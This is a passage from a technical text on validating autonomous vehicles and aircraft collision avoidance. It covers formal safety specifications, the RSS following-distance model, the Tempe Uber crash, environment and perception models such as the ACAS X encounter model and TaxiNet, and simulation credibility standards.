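$$\mathbf{G}\left(\text{report} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.5]}\left(\text{brake}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{stopped}\right)\right)$$

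$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", the arrow means "if this, then that", $\mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.5]}$ means "at some moment in the next 0.5 seconds", and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". The engineer also has to define the words in the formula. For example, "brake" could mean slowing at 8 m/s² or more, and "stopped" could mean a speed of zero. A program can then check any recorded or simulated run against the formula, and some tools also calculate how close the run came to violating it.

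Writing the formula reveals cases that are easy to miss in the English sentence. The formula requires the car to brake to a standstill even if the detector loses the obstacle after one frame. It also requires hard braking for an obstacle 300 metres away, which nobody intended, so the rule needs a distance limit. A car whose detector never reports anything satisfies the formula, because the condition before the arrow is never true. The formula therefore suits only the braking software, and the complete car needs a rule about the physical world, such as $\mathbf{G}(d > 0)$, where $d$ is the true distance to the obstacle.

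### A tolerable rate

If perception can never be perfect, a rule containing "always" needs a limit on how often the system may break it. ISO 21448 lists several ways to justify that limit. Developers can reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, match the safety of a comparable existing system, or show a *positive risk balance*, meaning the system prevents more harm than it causes. BMW used a positive risk balance for its Level 3 car.

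For false emergency braking, the standard's example divides the total distance that people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. False braking must not happen more than once in the resulting distance, and the standard then derives a test distance from this limit. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the comparison is strict because most false braking hurts nobody, but also lenient because it ignores the rear-end collisions that an emergency braking system cannot prevent.

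A failure rate also needs the right unit, because a rate that seems negligible per approach can mean frequent crashes across a fleet. In the braking example, the detector registers the obstacle too late about once in 3.5 million approaches. If 100,000 such cars each made ten approaches a day, one of them would crash every three or four days.

### A safe following distance

"Never touch the obstacle" is a workable rule when the obstacle stands still, but in traffic no controller can guarantee that its car will never be in a collision, because another driver can run into it even when it is parked. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that the car should never *cause* a collision and should allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses five common-sense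 rules mathematically: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

The rule against hitting someone from behind gives a minimum following distance:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time $\rho$ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at $a$ throughout that time. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

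Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 3$ m/s², $b_{\min} = 4$ m/s² and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before braking, by which time it has reached 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is about 43 metres, or a gap of just over two seconds. It depends heavily on how hard the rear car assumes the front car can brake:

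| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe following distance |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 28 m |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Unlimited | 68 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds properly whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to confirm that no collisions occur along the direction of travel. The proof does not apply if the front car brakes harder. Assuming unlimited braking would avoid this, but the car behind would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally.

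The standards body IEEE addressed these assumptions in its standard IEEE 2846. According to an overview of the draft (IEEE, 2022), the standard lists which aspects of other road users' motion a safety model must assume limits for in common driving situations. For a car following another, that is the front car's maximum braking. The limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, defined as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Developers still have to find the numbers, and IEEE has since published separate guidance on choosing them.

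A limit on how hard the car ahead might brake can be dangerously low if it comes from measured data that include no emergency braking. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, took values from almost three hours of drone recordings on a German university campus. The hardest braking by a vehicle ahead was about 2 m/s², although German rules for automated vehicles allow developers to assume a maximum of 10 m/s². With a limit of 2 m/s², the formula gives a following distance of zero. The formula doesn't strictly apply here, because its derivation assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one, but calculating the motion directly still gives only about 2 metres. A car that followed so closely would crash the first time the driver ahead braked hard.

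### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, close to the 20 m/s used in the braking example. The NTSB found that its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The braking example counts any detection beyond 35 metres as safe, so it would have classed this approach as a success.

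The car detected her, but its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never identified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, she was crossing away from a crosswalk and "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

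That hazard was easy to foresee. Signs on the central reservation prohibited crossing there, which suggests the city expected people to try. The reservation also had a brick pattern that looked like a path. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, but many uneventful trips had not made up for omitting the hazard.

The software also followed a rule that made the outcome worse. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so when the car detected an emergency, it did not brake for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. If its maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The car recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, followed these instructions and hit the woman at 39 mph. It reported no sensor or system failures,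 and the braking software would have passed a test of whether it obeyed its specification.

Other safeguards were missing too. The operator was streaming a television programme, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later changed its software to keep the movement record and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, although by then the scenario was already known.

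### Blame, harm and careful driving

Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in automated mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. If an engineer specifies "no collision" when the controller can only achieve "no blame", all 33 will count as failures of the controller, and a search algorithm will keep returning crashes that no software could have prevented. Safety claims can cause the same confusion. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, in which Nistér, Lee and colleagues present NVIDIA's alternative to RSS, promises that a car will not contribute to an unsafe situation. It states that safety regardless of what others do is impossible to guarantee, but a customer who hears "guaranteed safe" may expect that too.

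Counting only the crashes a controller is to blame for can hide real hazards. If a car brakes sharply for a shadow and the car behind hits it, the following-distance rule puts the responsibility on the car behind. The people in both cars are still hurt, and false braking is a hazard that engineers following ISO 21448 should list. A developer should therefore record every collision and judge separately which ones the controller could have prevented.

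Researchers disagree about whether formal rules can capture careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as an interpretation of the legal *duty of care*, the obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. They want it to match human judgment, allow normal driving and be simple enough to verify. People can inspect RSS and argue about its numbers, which they cannot do with an unwritten notion of care. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS does not state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences, and it offers a logic of obligations and permissions to fill the gap. It also says that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Mathematics cannot settle where that line belongs, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves want regulators to help set the values in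 RSS. Courts and regulators have their own standards, such as the careful human driver.

The Tempe crash suggests that the information the rules rely on is a bigger problem than the rules themselves. The woman was crossing illegally, but the fifth RSS rule would still have required the car to avoid her if it could do so without causing another accident, and it had more than five seconds. The rule could not have helped while the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. IEEE states that its standard does not cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system. Applying such rules to a learned controller requires separate assumptions about how late the detector may report an object and how wrong it may be about the object's type and path.

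## Building the model of the environment, the sensors and their faults

Engineers who want to know whether a car will ever hit an obstacle need a model of its brakes, its detector, the road and the obstacle. They choose what the model includes, what it holds fixed, and how it represents what varies. The braking car can be modelled in two lines of algebra, but a model of busy airspace can draw on millions of hours of radar records.

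### The braking model on paper

With a speed of $v = 20$ m/s, a delay of $\tau = 0.5$ s and braking at $b = 8$ m/s², the car's stopping distance is

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 10 + 25 = 35 \text{ m}$$

The sighting distance $D$ is normally distributed with a mean of 60 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres, so the chance that it is too short is

$$P(\text{collision}) = P(D < 35) = \Phi\left(\frac{35 - 60}{5}\right) = \Phi(-5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

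Here $\Phi(-5)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than five standard deviations below its mean. The result depends on several assumptions, most of which do not appear in the algebra:

- The car always arrives at exactly 20 m/s.
- The delay is always half a second, however busy the computer is.
- The brakes deliver 8 m/s² at once and until the car stops, which requires a dry road and good tyres.
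- The obstacle stands still, and nobody is driving close behind.
- The detector keeps reporting the obstacle after the first sighting.
- The sighting distance has the same normal distribution on every approach, and the curve is accurate even five standard deviations from the mean.
- No component fails, and no human intervenes.

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the detector alone.

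| Change to the model | Stopping distance | Chance of a collision per approach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 m | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Speed of 22 m/s | 41 m | 1 in 11,000 |
| Delay of 1 second | 45 m | 1 in 740 |
| Braking at 5 m/s², as on a wet road | 50 m | 1 in 44 |

A team that studied the neural network thoroughly could still misestimate the risk by a factor of about 80,000 because of the tyres. The tail of the curve is also uncertain, because even the shortest of a thousand measured sighting distances would probably be around 44 metres.

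### Bounds, distributions and learned simulators

Engineers can describe an uncertain quantity in three main ways. A *worst-case bound* gives only the limits the quantity must stay within. A *fitted distribution* also gives the probability of each value, estimated from data. A *learned simulator* is a neural network trained on recordings to generate new examples of, say, traffic or camera images. The table gives an example of each for the five main parts of a model.

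| Part of the model | Worst-case bound | Fitted distribution | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | Braking measured on wet and dry roads | A network that predicts the vehicle's motion |
| Other road or air users | The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at most | Turn and climb rates from radar records | Simulated drivers trained on recorded traffic |
| Sensors and perception | The distance error never exceeds 2 metres | Error rates counted on labelled images | Generated camera images |
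| Component faults | Any one sensor may fail at any moment | Failure rates from service records | Rarely practical, because recordings contain few faults |
| Human operators | The operator never intervenes | Measured reaction times and response rates | A network trained on operators' past behaviour |

The environment model must supply bounds if the claim is to be proved, and probabilities if the claim is about a failure rate. Physics is usually the easiest part to model, because the equations are well known and only values such as tyre grip are uncertain. Learned simulators can generate realistic detail that nobody knows how to write as an equation, such as the appearance of a wet street at night.

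Perception errors are harder to bound. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that a single error limit works in fairly constant surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary. A limit loose enough for fog would make a car drive very slowly in sunshine. They describe *perception contracts*, which let the permitted error depend on the true state, such as the distance to the runway. In one study of automated landing, researchers used these contracts to find which light levels and sun angles were safe. Peper and colleagues object that fixed error limits and a single known distribution are both too rigid for a new environment, so they give each error probability a range.

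A component fault usually enters the model as a second mode with its own parameter values. Suppose a leak halves the car's braking to 4 m/s² and goes unnoticed on one approach in a million. The car then needs 60 metres to stop, which is the average sighting distance, so it hits the obstacle half the time. This fault adds $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to the collision probability, more than the total risk in the original model.

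The simplest bound for human operators assumes that they never intervene. This is pessimistic, although it would have been accurate for the operator in the Tempe crash. A probability distribution over operators' responses can mislead if it ignores the circumstances. For example, pilots do not always follow instructions from TCAS, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, note that the pilot models then in use treated all encounters alike, so simulations could underestimate the risk in encounters where pilots were unlikely to respond. Londner and Moss used radar recordings of real TCAS encounters to build a model in which the pilot's response depends on the situation.

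### The encounter model behind ACAS X

Near-collisions are too rare to provide enough test cases for TCAS or its successor, ACAS X, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a model that generates artificial encounters. An encounter normally covers 50 seconds, from 40 seconds before the two aircraft are closest to 10 seconds after.

*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes a model built from about 24 million flight hours of data, collected from more than 120 radars across the United States over nine months. A first search for pairs of aircraft that came close to each other found 5.2 million candidates, and stricter tests reduced these to 943,386. The team then removed pairs in which neither aircraft was receiving air traffic control services, which a separate model covers. It also removed formation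 flights, parallel landings and encounters in special-use airspace, leaving 411,867 encounters.

Sixteen variables describe each encounter. They include the altitude band, the class of airspace, the speed, turn rate and climb rate of each aircraft, the angle between their paths and how far apart they pass. Drawing each variable independently would generate implausible combinations, such as a very fast turn during a very fast climb. Giving every combination its own probability would avoid this but require far more data than anyone has.

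A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows join the variables that directly depend on each other. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. For example, an arrow from altitude to airspace class means that each altitude band has its own set of airspace probabilities. The team compared candidate networks using a score that balances their complexity against the amount of data. For the separate model of uncontrolled flights, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, report that the best-scoring network needed 9,296 parameters, compared with 16 for a network without arrows and 7.65 million for a fully connected one.

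The team calculated the probabilities from counts of recorded encounters. In the lowest altitude band, 22,504 of the 197,960 encounters took place in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports, so its probability is 11.4 per cent. Before dividing, the team added one to every count so that no outcome had a probability of zero. As a result, Class B airspace has a probability of about 1 in 5,700 above 29,000 feet, although it does not extend that high. A few unrealistic encounters like this do little harm, but a fatal weakness could stay hidden if the model treated a rare manoeuvre as impossible.

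To generate an encounter, a program draws an altitude band, then an airspace class for that band, and continues through the network until it has set the positions of the aircraft at their closest point. A second network sets the turn and climb rates for each second of flight, based on the rates one second earlier. The program then works out where the aircraft must start to reach those positions if nobody intervenes. Engineers simulate the same encounter with and without the collision avoidance system and compare the results.

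The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares TCAS with ACAS Xa, a version of ACAS X, using an adaptation of the Lincoln model based on over 12 million flight hours of recorded European data. The simulated encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, roughly 2,500 times the recorded amount. They covered many more combinations of manoeuvres than the recordings but added no new information about how aircraft fly, so any error in the model's probabilities affects the whole simulation.

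Some of the original data may also reflect the behaviour of TCAS. The American radar records did not show which pilots were following its instructions, so the team could not remove the effect, but it expected little bias because few pilots appeared to respond. Using the same model for design and testing creates a further problem, because a mistake in the model could produce a faulty rule and also prevent the simulated tests from exposing it. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe early work on calculating avoidance rules directly from a model of aircraft motion, the approach that led to ACAS X.

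### Two models of TaxiNet's perception

Radar can measure how aircraft move, but validating a camera-based controller also requires a model of its images or of the errors it makes in reading them. TaxiNet is a neural network for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft on the ground. It estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the line. A simple rule turns these estimates into a steering command.

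Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, modelled the camera with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images. They trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator images taken at random positions and headings along 200 metres of one runway. The generator produces an image from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two, called *latent variables*, account for any other differences between images, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. The researchers connected the generator to TaxiNet so that they could calculate the most extreme steering command that any generated image would cause at a given position.

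The calculation required heavy simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that Katz and colleagues reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey images of 8 by 16, or from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced the generator with a smaller network that imitated it. One candidate network failed because it produced only images of the gaps between painted dashes. They noticed this by looking at the images and confirmed it by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest image the network could generate. That measure cannot reveal conditions missing from the training images, and they left other weather and times of day to future work.

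In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) modelled the errors instead. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known correct answers and counted how often it reported each of five position bands and three headings. The table shows their results for heading.

| True heading | Images | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
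|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages, and similar ones for position, replace the camera and the network. The researchers combined them with the steering rule and a simple model of the aircraft's movement to form a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A program could then calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps.

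Researchers can use the image generator to prove a guarantee that covers every image it can produce, but not to estimate how often the aircraft leaves the runway. They can estimate that from the error table, but the table averages over all the images in a band, which hides the effect of a particular shadow or skid mark. The generator represents only the camera, so researchers could still use it after retraining TaxiNet, but they would need a new error table. The two groups used different versions of TaxiNet, so their results do not show which method is more accurate.

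The table contains a zero because TaxiNet never reported "right" for any of the 2,101 images with a left heading. By the failure-free formula, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 700 at 95 per cent confidence. When Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals, they tried to allow for errors they had not observed, but the calculation became too slow, so they left those errors out. In the one case where they could compare results with and without them, the difference was very small. The Lincoln team's method of adding one to every count would have given such errors a nonzero probability.

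### Learned driving simulators

City traffic has too many interacting parts to model with an error table or a hand-drawn network. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, use both a simple and a detailed model of it. For tests in which another car cuts in, they extract 11,701 examples from a public data set and describe each by two numbers, the gap between the cars and their relative speed. For whole trips, they simulate a network of streets in which the behaviour of human drivers comes from large sets of driving data. Dangerous situations can develop from interactions between vehicles, without an engineer writing each one.

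A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will change and what the sensors will record. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the car's own actions. They can also create scenes that a fleet would almost never record, such as a tornado.

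Generating scenes with a world model adds variety. It also closes the loop, because the scene changes when the car steers or brakes. A recording cannot show what the cameras would have captured if the car had taken a different path. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) cites evidence that failures found in world models carry over to real systems.

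The drawback of a world model is that its assumptions are hard to inspect. Anyone reading the braking model can see "8 m/s²" and object that the road might be wet, but in a world model the equivalent assumption is spread across the network's weights. An engineer can request rain and get a convincing wet street without learning whether the simulated car loses the right amount of grip. The engineer also can't look up how often simulated drivers run red lights. A generated tornado may expose a weakness in the car's software, but it can't be used to estimate how often the car will meet one.

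Proofs have the same difficulty. Akinwande and colleagues point out that a GAN's latent variables have no direct physical meaning, so a guarantee over a range of their values does not correspond to any clear range of conditions. They built a small world model for an emergency-braking car and made each latent variable represent a physical condition, such as lighting, within stated limits. The car's state determines the geometry of the image, and the latent variables change only its appearance. This model has about 29,000 parameters and reproduced unseen colour images more faithfully than a GAN with 3.86 million.

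Akinwande and colleagues make the assumptions about lighting explicit again, so other people can question them. They do not show that the generated images match a real camera's. Their training and test images were 32 by 32 pixels and came from a driving simulator, and they state that their guarantees apply only to the system with the generated images.

### How a model goes wrong

Suppose an engineer adds a second camera and detector to the braking car, so that it brakes as soon as either detector reports the obstacle. If the two detectors are independent, the probability that both report too late is $(2.9 \times 10^{-7})^2$, or about one in 12 trillion. Now suppose that low sun affects one approach in a hundred and reduces both detectors' average sighting distance to 45 metres. Each detector is then late about once in 4,400 approaches, and multiplying the two rates gives a collision probability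 of one in 19 million. The correct figure is about one in 190,000, a hundred times higher, because nearly all the late sightings occur in the same one per cent of approaches.

Păsăreanu and colleagues make a similar assumption. They add a check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong, and let the system take up to ten images to get one that passes. In tests, 82.1 per cent of images passed. The model treats each attempt as independent, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if glare caused the first rejection, the next image will probably contain the same glare.

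Models built from observed events can also leave out rare ones. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) models a warehouse vehicle using 16 situations, one for each combination of a doorway, an obstacle, a person and another vehicle being present or absent. The researchers use tests to measure how often one situation leads to another and how often each ends in failure. They exclude any situation that did not occur in testing, and acknowledge that this could omit rare and dangerous cases. The German campus recordings also missed rare events, as they included no emergency braking. A bound based on physics, such as the hardest braking that tyres allow, does not require the event to have been recorded.

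Other road users may also behave unrealistically. In the cut-in test designed by Liu and colleagues, the other car follows a set path at constant speed, whatever the tested car does. The test is therefore easy to repeat, but it may produce crashes that a real driver would have avoided by braking. A model can also miss crashes by leaving out people who would react badly. To represent the hazard of unnecessary braking, for example, engineers would need to add a driver behind the braking car, with a following distance and a reaction time.

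Omissions are hardest to notice when a condition stays the same throughout the data. The warehouse model has no variable for lighting or a wet floor, so no calculation based on it can show whether they matter. The Lincoln model comes almost entirely from aircraft with pilots on board, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warn against applying it to drones without special care. It also contains exactly two aircraft in every encounter, because these are by far the most common encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2009) found in archived radar data that encounters with several aircraft were rarer than those with two but more frequent than expected. TCAS had special logic for these encounters, but nobody had tested it with an encounter model.

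## Checking the model against the real world

The main objection to model-based validation is that a safety calculation can be correct for the model but wrong about the real car. Engineers have to compare the model with measurements to answer this objection. No comparison can show that a model is right in general, so they aim for *credibility*, meaning how far someone can trust a simulation for the particular claim it supports. For example, a model of the braking car may predict accurately where the car usually stops but predict poorly how often it crashes.

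Checking a model against real tests does not require crashes, because safe approaches also provide sighting distances and braking rates. A team may therefore still need the model even if it has enough real tests to check it. This argument is weaker for rare events, because few measurements come from the extreme conditions that cause collisions.

### From a stated use to stated limits

Two official documents describe similar procedures for checking a simulation. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) is guidance from the European Commission's research centre for makers of driverless cars. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and brake while a driver supervises, and has an annex on simulation.

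Engineers start by stating what they will use the simulation for. Ciuffo and colleagues distinguish four uses: getting to know the system, choosing which physical tests to run, replacing some of those tests, and replacing all of them. The more physical testing the simulation replaces, the stronger the evidence for its accuracy has to be. The braking team, for example, might want to estimate the collision rate at 20 m/s on a dry road in daylight. That use requires the simulation to match the real car's sighting distance, delay and braking, but not its engine sound.

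The team then checks each part of the model separately, using different data from those they used to tune it. Otherwise the check shows only that the tuning worked. The measuring equipment also matters, because a model cannot be more accurate than the data behind it. Suppose the team's distance measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A true spread of 5 metres in the sighting distance would then look like 5.4 metres, and the calculated collision rate would be six times too high.

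Parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined, so the team also has to run the same approach on the track and in the simulator. The European guidance suggests doing this in stages. Engineers first replay a recorded drive and compare the simulated sensor data with the real data, then compare the perception software's output in each case. After that, they let the controller drive the simulated car, so that its errors can feed back through the loop. If the simulated car stops in the wrong place, the earlier comparisons help them find the cause.

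The next task is to put a number on the difference. Ciuffo and colleagues accept graphs only as supporting evidence and list several statistical measures, each of which can miss something important:

- The correlation between real and simulated distances can be a perfect 1 even if every simulated distance is 10 metres too long.
- A t-test compares averages, so a simulator with the right average and the wrong spread will usually pass.
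- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions, but it would need a few thousand real sightings to distinguish a spread of 5 metres from one of 5.5.

Both tests also assume that the model is accurate and reject it only if the data contradict that assumption. A team with few measurements will rarely find a contradiction, so a pass may mean only that the team did little testing. Reporting the range of errors that the data cannot rule out is more informative.

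Under the UNECE annex, manufacturers should estimate the uncertainty in the model's input data, parameters and structure, and work out how much the simulated results could vary because of it. They then add safety margins to match.

Finally, the team states where the model should not be used. Ciuffo and colleagues call the conditions covered by real data the *validation domain*, and want manufacturers to say how far their use of the model extends beyond it. For example, a vehicle model checked only at city speeds should not support a claim about motorways. The car can also monitor in operation whether it is within some of these limits.

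### An error of half a metre

The braking model assumes that sighting distances have a standard deviation of 5 metres. Suppose the true figure is 5.5 metres. The car still needs 35 metres to stop, but a sighting that short is now about 4.5 standard deviations below the mean instead of five. The collision probability rises from $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ per approach, so a 10 per cent increase in the spread makes collisions nearly ten times as frequent.

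| True standard deviation | Chance of a collision per approach |
|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 1 in 72 million |
| 5 m | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 5.5 m | 1 in 365,000 |
| 6 m | 1 in 65,000 |

A team can detect an error of this size only with enough measurements. If sighting distances follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a standard deviation measured from $n$ sightings is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

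With 200 sightings and a spread of 5 metres, the standard error is 0.25 metres. A difference of half a metre is then two standard errors, roughly the point at which statisticians stop attributing a difference to chance.

Even so, 200 sightings leave the collision rate very uncertain. If the measured spread is exactly 5 metres, the 95 per cent interval for the true spread runs from 4.55 to 5.55 metres. The corresponding collision rates run from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 300,000. The team would need about 2,700 sightings to know the rate to within a factor of two, and would still have to assume that the normal curve holds far from the mean.

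The sightings provide almost no evidence for that assumption. The shortest of 200 sightings would probably be around 46 metres, so the team would have no data between 35 and 46 metres. Suppose that glare reduces the average sighting distance to 45 metres on one approach in a thousand. The car would then crash about once in 43,000 approaches, 80 times as often as the model predicts, but a sample of 200 approaches would have an 82 per cent chance of including none with glare. The model's collision rate is therefore an extrapolation, even for the road where the team took its measurements.

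Once the team knows about glare, it can measure sighting distances when the sun is low, fit a separate distribution to them, and use weather records to estimate how often the car will encounter those conditions. This replaces a guess about the tail of the original distribution with two measurable quantities.

To allow for the uncertain spread, a cautious team would assume 5.55 metres and report a collision rate of 1 in 300,000. If that is too high, the team can reduce the car's speed. At 19 m/s the car stops in 32 metres, which is five standard deviations below the mean even with the larger spread, and the rate falls back to about the original figure. Slowing down by 1 m/s therefore makes up for the uncertain spread, but not for an unknown condition such as glare, which the safety case must also address.

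### Three frameworks and no common pass mark

The international standards body ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506 on 7 October 2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying the virtual environments in which developers test automated vehicles. The scheme assesses these environments at three levels: how well the simulation performs, how its developers built it, and how people use it. Performance and use need separate assessment because an accurate simulator can still produce bad evidence if a team checks it on dry roads and then uses it for wet ones.

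The standard grew out of research funded by the Canadian transport department. Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues checked their approach with physical tests on the department's track and developed a qualification procedure from the findings, as described in *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*. Anctil and Khastgir later led the ISO project. ISO's draft covered both closed-loop simulation and open-loop simulation, in which the software receives recorded or generated data but cannot change what happens next. Manufacturers can use the standard to support an application under UN Regulation 185, the new international rules for automated driving, but must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

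| Document | Applies to | What it asks for | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 34506 | Virtual tests of automated driving | Qualification of the simulation's performance, development and use | None mentioned by Highways News |
| European Commission guidance | Virtual tests of fully automated vehicles | Evidence on how the manufacturer manages, describes, verifies and validates the simulation | None |
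| Annex 5 of UN Regulation 171 | Virtual tests of driver assistance | Similar evidence, plus safety margins for uncertain results | Each manufacturer sets and justifies its own |

The European guidance is voluntary. Manufacturers that follow it compare the simulation with reality, keep records of versions and data, show that the staff are competent, check the code for errors, and find out which inputs affect the results most. The guidance offers scoring scales for these tasks, several of them from NASA, which developed its method after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The top level of NASA's five-level scale for validation requires every output to agree with the real system across its full range of operation, which for a crash simulation would require crashing real cars.

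Ciuffo and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to set meaningful thresholds for every kind of simulation. They want the manufacturer to justify a target level of credibility and agree it with the authority. The UNECE annex also leaves the threshold to the manufacturer, who should justify it for the purpose of the test. Most of the annex uses "should" rather than "shall". The assessor may test the complete simulation and, if the results do not match physical tests closely enough, may ask for the simulated or physical tests to be repeated.

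The accuracy a simulator needs depends on what it is used to estimate, which is a good reason not to set one accuracy threshold for everyone. An error of half a metre in the spread of sighting distances hardly affects an estimate of where the car usually stops, but it changes the estimated collision rate tenfold. Without a common threshold, however, a manufacturer with a poor simulator has an incentive to choose a generous one, and an assessor needs considerable expertise to challenge it. One solution is to derive the threshold from the claim. If the braking team wants to estimate the collision rate to within a factor of two, it has to know the spread to within about 3 per cent. An assessor can check that calculation without deciding how accurate simulators should be in general.

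### Measuring the mismatch

Peper and colleagues divide a system's possible states into small regions and check in each one whether their perception model still fits a new environment. A region's score is the probability, given new data, that all its error rates lie within the model's ranges.

They tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. The state space had 576 regions, and they built the model from 200 position estimates in each. On four new datasets from the original environment, the typical score was between 0.65 and 0.78. They then created ten new environments by adding a constant error to the position estimates, and the score fell to zero in all of them.

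These changes were large. The agent always reached its goal in the original environment, but succeeded in only 2.5 to 50.5 per cent of runs in the altered ones. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not be certain whether those environments still fitted the model. The experiment shows that the method can detect a large mismatch, which a team would also notice from the failures. It gives no evidence that the method would detect a change as small as the extra half metre in the braking example.

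The overall score is also a median, so the model may fit up to half the regions worse than the score indicates. Peper and colleagues chose the median because regions with little data made the lowest score unstable, but such a region may be the one that matters most for a safety claim. Their formal guarantee covers only the more cautious version, which uses the lowest score.

Widening the model's ranges makes a new environment more likely to fit but weakens the safety guarantee, because the calculation has to allow for worse behaviour. For the agent that always reached its goal, the model guaranteed success in only 58 per cent of runs. A team that reports a high score for fit should therefore also report how much safety the model still guarantees.

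### Pairing real runs with simulated ones

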